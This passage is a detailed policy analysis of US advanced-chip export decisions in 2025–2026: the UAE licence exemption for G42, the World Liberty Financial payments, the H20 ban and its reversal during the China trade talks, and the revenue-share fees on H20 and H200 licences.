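In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from the missile technology list and allowed the UAE government, G42 and G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence. It also allowed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to do so for their operations in the UAE. All other recipients there still need a licence. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, and the Italian newspaper Il Foglio understood it the same way (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante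 il rischio cinese*).

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS left the phrase undefined. American authorities could investigate and punish G42 much more easily if it had to move its ownership and management to the United States, but very little would change if it only had to register a parent company in Delaware, with Sheikh Tahnoon still in charge.

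BIS also gave the Secretary of Commerce the decision on which companies join the UAE list. A company applies to the Secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which have a formal role in ordinary licensing, have none in this procedure. After a company joins the list, no department reviews its individual purchases in advance.

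BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its help in the American war against Iran, its improved system for controlling sensitive goods, and Emirati investment of over $1 trillion in the United States. Better Emirati controls are a valid security reason because they would reduce the risk of diversion. Help against Iran is a reason to reward an ally, but it is weak evidence that G42 will keep Chinese customers away from its chips. Freifeld (2026) noted in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change would also create revenue for American technology companies.

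Much less is public about chip deliveries than about export permissions. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to install about 27,000 GPUs, starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger installations from the middle of 2027. That is fewer than Humain had permission to buy a year earlier and less than a twentieth of the 600,000 it had talked about. Stargate UAE's partners had scheduled its first operations for 2026. Nvidia told The National in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" despite the war with Iran (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Neither company's announcements include a count of chips in working data centres, and the gap between announced and installed chips is probably still very large.

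### The security conditions and who checks them

The conditions on the Gulf sales are mostly secret. The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that its authorisations depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, complained that the department had not published them. Chavez expected licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites, require usage logs and audits, and give American officials the right to inspect. Microsoft and G42 have not released their agreement either.

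A committee of Microsoft and G42 representatives is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance with that agreement. Microsoft has good reasons to take this seriously, since it could lose future licences over a scandal. But it also owns part of G42, the company it is checking. The agreement covers only the systems Microsoft runs. Neither Stargate UAE nor Humain had an equivalent when Chavez wrote.

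For chips outside Microsoft's systems, the work falls largely on BIS, which keeps an export control officer in the UAE and cooperates with the local authorities. Other restrictions still apply to companies on the licence-free list. For example, a supplier that knows its chips are for a prohibited military use needs a licence.

G42 has also written its own security standard, the Assurance Compute Framework, which it announced in February 2026 as part of a State Department programme. Senate Democrats object that this lets a company with a history of Chinese ties help define the rules for its own purchases. They have a point, but a company's own standard can still be useful if someone independent checks it. BIS has not announced any check for the UAE like the yearly outside certification in the AI Diffusion Rule.

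The officials also have to check both whether G42 has shipped chips to China and whether Chinese companies are using the chips from abroad. An inspector can check for shipments by visiting a data centre and counting the chips, which is fairly easy at a few enormous sites and much easier than tracing chips through dozens of small resellers. Checking for remote use is different, because the inspector needs customer records and has to know who really owns each customer. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers the Gulf too, and its limit for Chinese customers is equivalent to only 200 GB300s per data centre. But a Chinese customer hidden behind a company in a third country could still escape the rule if the supplier did not know.

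### Arguments for and against the sales

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states will build large data centres anyway, and that the United States is safer if they use American technology. Chavez notes that China had already made inroads in the region, and G42's history with Huawei shows that Gulf states could realistically have chosen Chinese technology instead. But Chinese companies had few AI chips to spare in 2025, so the United States could probably have made the UAE wait, or accept stricter conditions, without the UAE turning to Huawei that year.

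They also point out that American companies would run most of the chips. A cloud company that operates a site can see its customers' accounts, refuse suspicious customers and cut off access. This protection is substantial and covers four fifths of the chips in the preliminary agreement with the UAE. It does not cover G42's share or the data centres that Humain operates itself.

The Middle East Institute argues more broadly that the United States must build abroad as well as at home to stay ahead of China in a "compute marathon", which the side with more computing power wins. Whether this is right depends largely on what limits construction. Chips in Abu Dhabi add to the computing power American developers can use if those developers have enough chips but too little electricity at home, whereas if chips are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for data centres in places like Texas.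 BIS asserted that its July 2026 rule would not compromise construction at home, but it gave no figures.

In the marathon argument, computing power in the Gulf also counts as American. That is reasonable in peacetime for a site that Microsoft runs. But the land, buildings and power supply belong to companies that the Emirati and Saudi states control, and in a serious dispute those governments could seize the equipment or demand a larger share of its use. A campus in Abu Dhabi is also within range of Iranian missiles.

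Critics inside and outside the government have worried most about China. A February statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asserts that national security officials tried hard to stop the sale to the UAE and warned that G42 could channel technology to China. The statement is by Democrats who oppose the sale, but Biden officials had expressed the same worry when Sheikh Tahnoon approached them for chips. No public evidence shows that G42 has diverted any of the chips it received under these agreements. But the companies have had most of the chips only briefly, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

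Another objection is that the Gulf governments might use the chips to surveil their own citizens. In 2022 BIS cited AI surveillance of citizens as one reason for restricting exports to China. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy. According to the Senate Democrats' report, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. BIS did not address surveillance in its reasons for the July 2026 rule. It may have judged that the UAE, as a military partner, would not use such tools against the United States, but its 2022 objection was about China's treatment of its own people.

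Chavez takes a middle position. He thinks the partnerships could become a model for spreading American AI if Washington adds proper oversight, but warns that without it they may end up American in name only. Since he wrote, the government has removed licence requirements for the UAE's main companies and published no oversight arrangement to replace them.

### World Liberty Financial

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial for $500 million. Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, who became his Middle East envoy, had founded the company in 2024. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year after the agreement, and a company spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2026).

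The buyers reportedly paid $187 million up front to entities tied to the Trump family and $31 million to entities tied to the Witkoff family. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 is firmer evidence. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators wrote that the disclosure shows the president received $263 million in income from the deal. The disclosure also lists third parties as owning 61.75% of World Liberty's two holding companies.

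Peng Xiao of G42 and the company's general counsel, Martin Edelman, also joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working for G42.

In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second transaction, in which MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, would use World Liberty's USD1 stablecoin to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds dollars in reserve and keeps the interest they earn while people hold the tokens. At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would receive about $30 million of that. This estimate is consistent with the disclosure, since the 38.25% of the company that third parties do not own would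 earn about $31 million.

The preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year followed about two weeks later. In July 2026, BIS allowed G42 to receive chips without a licence and, in the same rule, said it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX.

The White House denies any connection. Its counsel, David Warrington, told ABC News that Trump "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". World Liberty's spokesman told CNN that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in the sale of the stake, or any involvement in the company since taking office. Warrington also said in February 2026 that Witkoff had divested. But Fortune (2025) found that Witkoff still held World Liberty interests in an ethics disclosure of August 13, 2025, so he had a stake in the company when the two governments announced their chip agreement. The denials cover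 who negotiated and managed the deals, but not whether the money arrived, and Trump could benefit from it without having negotiated anything.

These facts establish a serious conflict of interest, because the same Emirati official wanted chips from the American government and was paying the president's family. The public and Congress did not know about the stake when they judged the chip agreements in 2025. Showing that the payments changed a decision is much harder. Senate Democrats list ten government actions that benefited the UAE after the purchase, but such a list would be long for any rich ally, and this one includes decisions with other obvious supporters. For instance, Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all wanted the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn.

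Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for the same number of chips as G42, on the same day, without any known stake in World Liberty. This suggests that G42 could have obtained the November 2025 authorisation without the payment, though the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has business ties in Saudi Arabia. If Sheikh Tahnoon was paying for quick approval, he did not get it, since G42 waited ten months after the purchase and American companies in the UAE received licences first.

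The July 2026 rule fits the suspicion better. By then the UAE's companies had a privilege that Saudi Arabia's Humain did not. The UAE's defence partnership and its role in the war with Iran could explain favourable treatment for the country as a whole. They do less to explain why BIS singled out MGX, and BIS gave no reason. MGX invests heavily in AI, including in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may simply have been planning large orders. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, notes that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings influenced Commerce, but officials would be very unlikely to put such evidence in a regulation.

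Records of who argued for G42 and MGX inside the administration, and testimony about what those people knew of the payments, would be much more informative than the dates. The five Democratic senators asked Republican committee chairmen in June 2026 to hold hearings and question officials under oath. In October a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty, claiming that the UAE-linked deals violated the Constitution. World Liberty replied that it follows all American laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*).

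## The H20 ban, its reversal and the trade talks with China

In April 2025, a month before the Gulf agreements, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence. Over the following months, China slowed its exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in phones, weapons and electric cars, and some American manufacturers had to stop work. Senior US officials said in June that they would not trade the H20 for rare earths. In July the government promised Nvidia the licences, and senior officials said that the chip had been part of the trade negotiations with China.

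### The April licence requirement

In a filing to investors, Nvidia (2025) reported that the government told it about the requirement on April 9. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The October 2023 limits had not restricted either measure, so Nvidia had been able to export the H20. The government's stated reason for the new requirement was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On April 14 it told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

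Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The final charge was $4.5 billion, for H20s it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. Nvidia put lost sales at a further $15 billion, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025).

The supercomputer justification for the ban was credible, because a large data centre full of H20s would meet the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China had also warned the administration about the H20 in January, before the tariff dispute became serious.

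The timing gives some reason to suspect that the H20 ban was retaliation. On April 4, five days before the notice to Nvidia, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. But the public learned of the ban from Nvidia, almost a week after the company did. A government that wanted to pressure Beijing would probably have announced the ban itself.

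### Geneva, London and the countermeasures

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 11 and agreed to a 90-day tariff truce. China was supposed to restore access to rare earths, but it delayed the export licences, and American manufacturers began shutting down operations. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, China for its part objected to the guidance on Huawei's chips that BIS had issued when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

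The US government responded with new export controls on chip-design software, jet engine parts, ethane and nuclear materials. The Commerce Department gave military reasons for them. It told the software company Cadence that its products posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, and it told an ethane producer that the gas could serve China's military-civil fusion strategy. Yet Commerce imposed some of these controls without informing the other agencies normally involved, according to *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics.

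Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon gave a different reason, saying on CNBC that if China wanted to annoy the United States, Trump could "annoy you back equally". In late June he said that once China delivered the rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). By July 3, Commerce had told the software companies that it had lifted the restrictions on them, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*.

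This episode is the clearest case of bargaining in this history. Officials imposed the controls during a dispute, said what they wanted in return, and removed the controls when China began to provide it. The episode also showed that Commerce was willing to cite a military risk for a control it meant to trade away, which makes the stated reason for the H20 ban slightly less reliable as evidence.

The administration was not yet offering to ease the H20 controls in the trade talks. When the London talks opened on June 9, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the United States might ease controls on other chips but not on "very, very high end Nvidia stuff" such as the H20, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reported. Huang was already urging the government to reverse the chip controls.

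*US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved* (Chen, Potkin, Freifeld and colleagues, 2025) cited two people briefed on the London talks, who said that China had agreed to speed up licences for civilian manufacturers, but not for the special magnets that American companies need for fighter jets and missiles. Chinese negotiators appeared to link those magnets to the American controls on AI chips. The civilian licences would last only six months, so China could threaten the supply again before the end of the year.

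### The explanations officials gave

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD also expected to resume sales of its MI308. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Lutnick explained the decision on July 15. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reported Bessent's and Sacks's remarks, while Lutnick spoke to Reuters and CNBC.

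| Date in 2025 | Official | On a trade with China | On the H20 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Hassett | The H20 is not on offer | Very high-end |
| June 11 | Bessent | No chips for rare earths | "Very upper-end" |
| July 15 | Bessent | "A negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" | Huawei has an equivalent |
| July 15 | Lutnick | "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" | Nvidia's "fourth-best" |
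| July 15 | Sacks | Part of the overall trade negotiation | "Heavily deprecated" |

Bessent's two statements are hard to reconcile. In June he told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" and cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). Both could be true if the American side treated lifting the ban as a possible concession in the London talks but did not decide to make it until afterwards. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, Bessent avoided the phrase and called the decision "part of a mosaic".

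China's Commerce Ministry contradicted all three officials. Its July 18 statement, translated in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025), said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that it had approved the H20 on its own initiative. The dates support the ministry, since the US Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on chip-design software by July 3. But Beijing also had a reason to deny a trade, because it would owe nothing in return for a concession it had not requested.

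Descriptions of the H20 also changed in five weeks, from a very upper-end product to an outdated one. Lutnick's ranking was probably fair, but it compared the H20 with Nvidia's other chips, which China could not legally buy. For security, the important comparison is with what Chinese companies could get from Huawei. Bessent made that comparison cautiously, saying approval would rest on "a judgment" that Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip.

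Lutnick gave a further reason, that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology, NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* reported. This dependence argument assumes that Chinese developers would prefer the H20 to Huawei's chips, but not that the H20 is harmless. They might prefer it even if the hardware were equal, because it runs Nvidia's widely used software.

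### The objections and the administration's answers

Members of both parties objected within a day. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies were mass-producing, especially in memory (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). In a letter, two senior Democrats also disputed Bessent's claim about Huawei (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They asked why, after three months, the administration was removing a control it had imposed because the chips were helping China develop dangerous AI.

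On July 28, twenty former officials and policy experts sent Lutnick a letter asking him to restore the ban. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group whose head also signed, published the letter.

The signatories mainly argued that the H20 outperforms even the banned H100 at inference, which is true of only some inference. They also expected China's armed forces to use the chips and the models built on them. Their only direct evidence of this was little more than a State Department claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped the military. However, BIS had relied on much the same reasoning in its October 2022 rule.

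They also argued that making more H20s would use components and packaging plants that Nvidia needed for its Blackwell chips. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered H20s worth $16 billion. The argument applied to new production but not to the H20s Nvidia already had in stock, which no American customer was waiting for. *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (AP News, 2025) reports that Huang said in Beijing that Nvidia would need time to increase production once orders came in.

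The signatories also warned that China would now ask for more, and that allies might doubt American resolve. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote that China had tried for over 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He thought allies would wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China when Washington was prepared to trade its restrictions away.

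The administration answered mainly by playing down the chip. Sacks said the policy of withholding state-of-the-art chips had not changed. In August, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue, Bessent went further, saying the government could negotiate over the H20 because it raised no national security issues, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). He needed to explain why the supercomputer risk the government had described in April no longer applied. Calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip also did not answer the point about inference.

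### The rule on subsidiaries

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could buy American goods through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not listed. BIS closed this gap on September 29 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically covered any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another came under the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said such loopholes had undermined national security "for too long".

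Trade concerns affected the rule before it appeared. Officials had a draft by the London talks in June and were debating when to release it to avoid disrupting the talks. In late July, the technology site 3DTested covered a report that the administration had frozen new export restrictions to help the negotiations and secure a meeting with President Xi.

On October 9, ten days after BIS issued the subsidiaries rule, China announced much broader controls on rare earths that would apply worldwide. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and Bessent announced the same day that the United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted with some surprise that the announcement came from him rather than from BIS, which had written the rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists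 the suspension beside a tariff cut and a pause in port fees. China promised to suspend the October controls, license exports of rare earths for American users, and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, six weeks after issuing it. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS said only that it would keep evaluating the security interests involved, without claiming that the subsidiaries had become less dangerous. The same notice scheduled the rule's return for November 2026.

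The suspension probably weakened chip controls only slightly. Advanced AI chips already needed a licence for any buyer in China, so the rule mattered more for other goods, such as parts for chipmaking machines. BIS estimated that the suspension would save companies 245 licence applications, less than 1% of its yearly total. That estimate understates the effect, because companies facing a presumption of denial often don't apply.

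The rule did not return on schedule. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the pause to January 10, 2027 and gave no security reason (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The day the extension was published, China announced that it would prolong several of its own suspensions by two months (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Two weeks later, it extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use goods to January 27 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Both governments were now extending their suspensions of security controls and trade measures together, about two months at a time.

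### The refusal to sell Blackwell chips

Blackwell was a harder test than the H20 because China had just increased pressure over rare earths. In August 2025 Trump did not rule out a deal on Blackwell, telling reporters, "I wouldn't make a deal with that, although it's possible," according to Hunnicutt and Jones. Huang asked for permission to sell the chips, and Trump wanted to raise the request with Xi in South Korea, according to the Wall Street Journal story excerpted in AllSides' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China* (2025).

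The advisers who talked him out of it included Rubio, Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. According to TipRanks's summary of the same story, they objected that the sales would threaten national security and strengthen China's AI data centres. Greer's opposition is especially informative because access to Blackwell would have been a valuable concession for a trade negotiator to offer. Lutnick had defended the H20 in July because it was not among Nvidia's three best chips, and he applied the same standard to Blackwell.

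After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). He then told CBS that the United States would not let anybody else have the most advanced chips, according to Rev's transcript, *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025). But within three weeks the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy a combined 70,000 Blackwell chips.

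The White House told other agencies that it would not let Nvidia sell China even the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip, according to The Information, cited in Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). The Information also reported that several Chinese customers already had samples. Nvidia told The Wire China that it had not planned, designed or produced any product of that name.

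Officials left open the possibility of selling Blackwell to China later. The White House press secretary said the White House was not interested in selling it "at this time", and Bessent suggested that China might get the chip once it was outdated (Clifford, 2025, *Nvidia’s Blackwell Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’*). A chip remains just as useful to a Chinese laboratory after Nvidia releases a better one, so Bessent's position makes sense only if the aim is to keep China some distance behind. Jake Sullivan had rejected that "sliding scale" approach in 2022.

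### Technical evidence, company pressure and rare earths

New technical evidence is the weakest explanation for the July reversal. Bessent called the H20 a very upper-end chip on June 11, so he must have learned of any discovery that changed his mind in the following five weeks. No official published such a discovery. Officials may have seen a classified assessment of Huawei's chips, but they could have described its conclusion to Congress, where Moolenaar was asking for a briefing.

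The same explanation appeared in December, when Trump approved sales of the H200. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the discussions said Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so comparing whole systems may be legitimate. But Bessent made a different comparison in July, and officials cited Huawei's progress each time they wanted to approve a sale.

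Company pressure fits the July dates better. Huang saw Trump four days before the announcement, and officials then repeated Huang's arguments about keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Company pressure would also explain why the United States approved the H20 after carrying out its side of the London agreement. But Huang had wanted the ban lifted since April, and his access to Trump did not get it lifted in May or June.

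China's restrictions on rare earths were doing the United States much more harm by then, and the London talks had not ended them. The six-month licences would run out, magnets for military use were still blocked, and Washington had already given up the countermeasures it had created to get the restrictions lifted. H20 sales were one of the few concessions it had left to offer. China may not have promised anything specific in return, and Lutnick gave Reuters no details of the supposed exchange. The administration could still have hoped that allowing the sales would keep the talks going.

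The H20 reversal probably resulted from both pressures. The rare-earth shortage made officials willing to give up a security control, which they had said in June they would not do, and Huang had given them reasons to think this one was worth little. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule can be explained without company influence, since the White House listed it among the terms of a trade deal.

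Neither pressure was enough to get Blackwell sales approved in October, although both were at least as strong as in July. Political risk may have played a part, and China was by then discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so offering Blackwell might have gained little. But the advisers' reported objections were about China's computing power. Their success suggests that security concerns still limited how powerful a chip the administration would let China buy, even though they no longer blocked every chip below that limit.

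It is doubtful how much the United States got in return. The White House had said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, but in May 2026 China was still tightly restricting some of them, which disrupted American aerospace and chip manufacturing, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026). That month Greer said that negotiators in Beijing had not discussed chip controls at all, although the administration had reportedly cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. If Greer was right, the administration no longer needed China to ask before approving a chip far stronger than the one it had banned a year earlier.

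## Payment for export licences on the H20 and H200

In July 2025 the government promised Nvidia licences for the H20 without mentioning a price. The Commerce Department issued the first licences more than three weeks later, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips. In December President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. China then kept most of the chips out of its market, and Nvidia stopped the licensed sales in November 2026.

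### The August 2025 agreement

Huang met Trump on August 6, and Commerce began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). On August 11, Trump told reporters that Huang had asked to sell the H20 in China and that he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". Trump wanted 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. AMD agreed to pay the same share of its revenue from the MI308.

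The government put very little of this in writing. An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security said the licences did not list the payment as a condition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Some of the bureau's career staff, including lawyers, first learned of the agreement from the news. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but published no regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Without a regulation, outsiders could not tell when the companies had to pay or what counted as revenue.

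Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the agreement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under Biden, said she knew of no precedent for the agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser who now works for a trade association, asked how the other departments would review these licences on their merits if the president had already agreed a price.

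### What 15% would have raised

In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement stopped it. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, as Computer Weekly reported. Together these make $7.1 billion, which is the best available estimate of what Nvidia would have sold in that quarter without the ban:

15% × $7.1 billion = about $1.1 billion

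On the sales Nvidia actually made, the share would have been about $0.7 billion.

Sales of $7.1 billion a quarter, a rate that stockpiling may have inflated, would have brought the government about $4.3 billion over a year. That is less than a thousandth of annual federal revenue, too little to make much difference to the national budget, though a president could still promote it as an achievement. It is also more than 20 times the $200 million BIS budget that Gina Raimondo complained about.

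### The Constitution and the ban on licence fees

Article I of the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has interpreted this ban strictly, and three of its decisions are relevant to the 15% charge.

In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court allowed the government to charge 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp showed that the package was exempt from the domestic tobacco tax, and its price did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco. The Court therefore treated the charge as payment for a service.

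In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for goods on their way abroad, even though the tax did not single out exports. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, all nine justices struck down a harbour charge on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value. The government had defended the charge as a fee for using the ports, but the Court found cargo value a poor measure of how much an exporter used them.

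The H20 charge looks much worse by these standards. Its rate was 120 times that of the harbour charge, it rose with the value of the sale, and it paid for no service. In the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called it an ordinary tax under another name and doubted that it would last.

The government has one good constitutional argument. Nvidia's H20s are made in Asia and can go to China without entering the United States, so they may not be "exported from any State". None of the three cases involved goods that had never been in the country.

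That argument does not apply to the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids any fee in connection with "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, wherever the goods are. Officials could reply that the companies were paying for the right to sell, not for the paperwork. But they would still need a law authorising the charge, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Geoffrey Gertz of the think tank Center for a New American Security could not tell which authority the administration was relying on and thought there was a very good chance that courts would strike the arrangement down.

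### Whether the payment was voluntary

The simplest defence of the payments is that Nvidia and AMD chose to make them, so they were a gift and not a tax. The companies never objected in public, and the licences apparently did not mention the payments. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, doubted that either company would sue, because they had "agreed".

Trump's account weakens this defence, because he said he wanted the payment in return for lifting the restriction. A company in that position can refuse to pay only by giving up the sale. The Supreme Court took a similar view of building permits in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), holding that a public body could not make a permit depend on a payment out of proportion to the harm the building would do. That case concerned property rights, and courts might not extend it to exports.

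Defending the payment as voluntary also created a practical problem for the administration. To be lawful as a gift, the payment had to be separate from the licence, but Nvidia could then stop making it. Nvidia warned investors that any request for a percentage of revenue could expose the company to litigation and help competitors who didn't have to pay.

The payment arrangement could last a long time despite its weak legal basis if nobody challenges it. Nvidia had more to gain from the licences than from a lawsuit, and the Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on court review of government agencies. A company that refused to pay and then failed to get a licence would be best placed to sue. Harrell expected such lawsuits eventually if export fees became routine.

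### Whether Nvidia paid anything

Nvidia shipped no H20s under the new licences in the first weeks, according to its August 2025 filing, quoted by Capital Brief. H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call by VectorShift, a site that condenses company reports. If all of those chips had gone to China under the agreement, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

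Nvidia may have paid even less than that. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales and that it had been "unable to sell our H20 inventory". The $50 million may therefore have come from customers outside China. The report's account of the H20 licences mentions no payment to the US government. Nvidia therefore paid little or nothing for the H20 licences, but its accounts do not show what AMD paid.

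### How much stronger the H200 is

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China for a 25% fee (JD Supra). Huang later testified that Trump had first asked for 50%.

Nvidia sold the H200 as one of its leading products in the rest of the world. The table compares it with the H20, using the earlier example of running a model with 70 billion parameters.

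| | H20 | H200 | H200 as a multiple of H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 6.7 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 57 | 69 | 1.2 |
| Tokens per second, 100 users together | 2,100 | 6,900 | 3.2 |

The H200 is about a fifth faster than the H20 when serving a single user, but more than three times as fast when serving 100. It does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast, and its advantage in training is close to that because training depends mostly on arithmetic.

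Officials had defended H20 sales by pointing out that the chip was weak, but they couldn't say the same of the H200.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out Trump's decision on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States.

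BIS does not explain these two limits in the rule. The H200 is about a quarter below both. AMD advertises the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,900, just under the TPP limit. BIS probably started from the two chips that Trump had named and set the limits above them. The TPP limit excludes Nvidia's Blackwell GB300, which has a TPP of 60,000.

To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that exports to China will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. This resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers first that Nvidia had campaigned against, except that here Nvidia itself certifies that it has complied.

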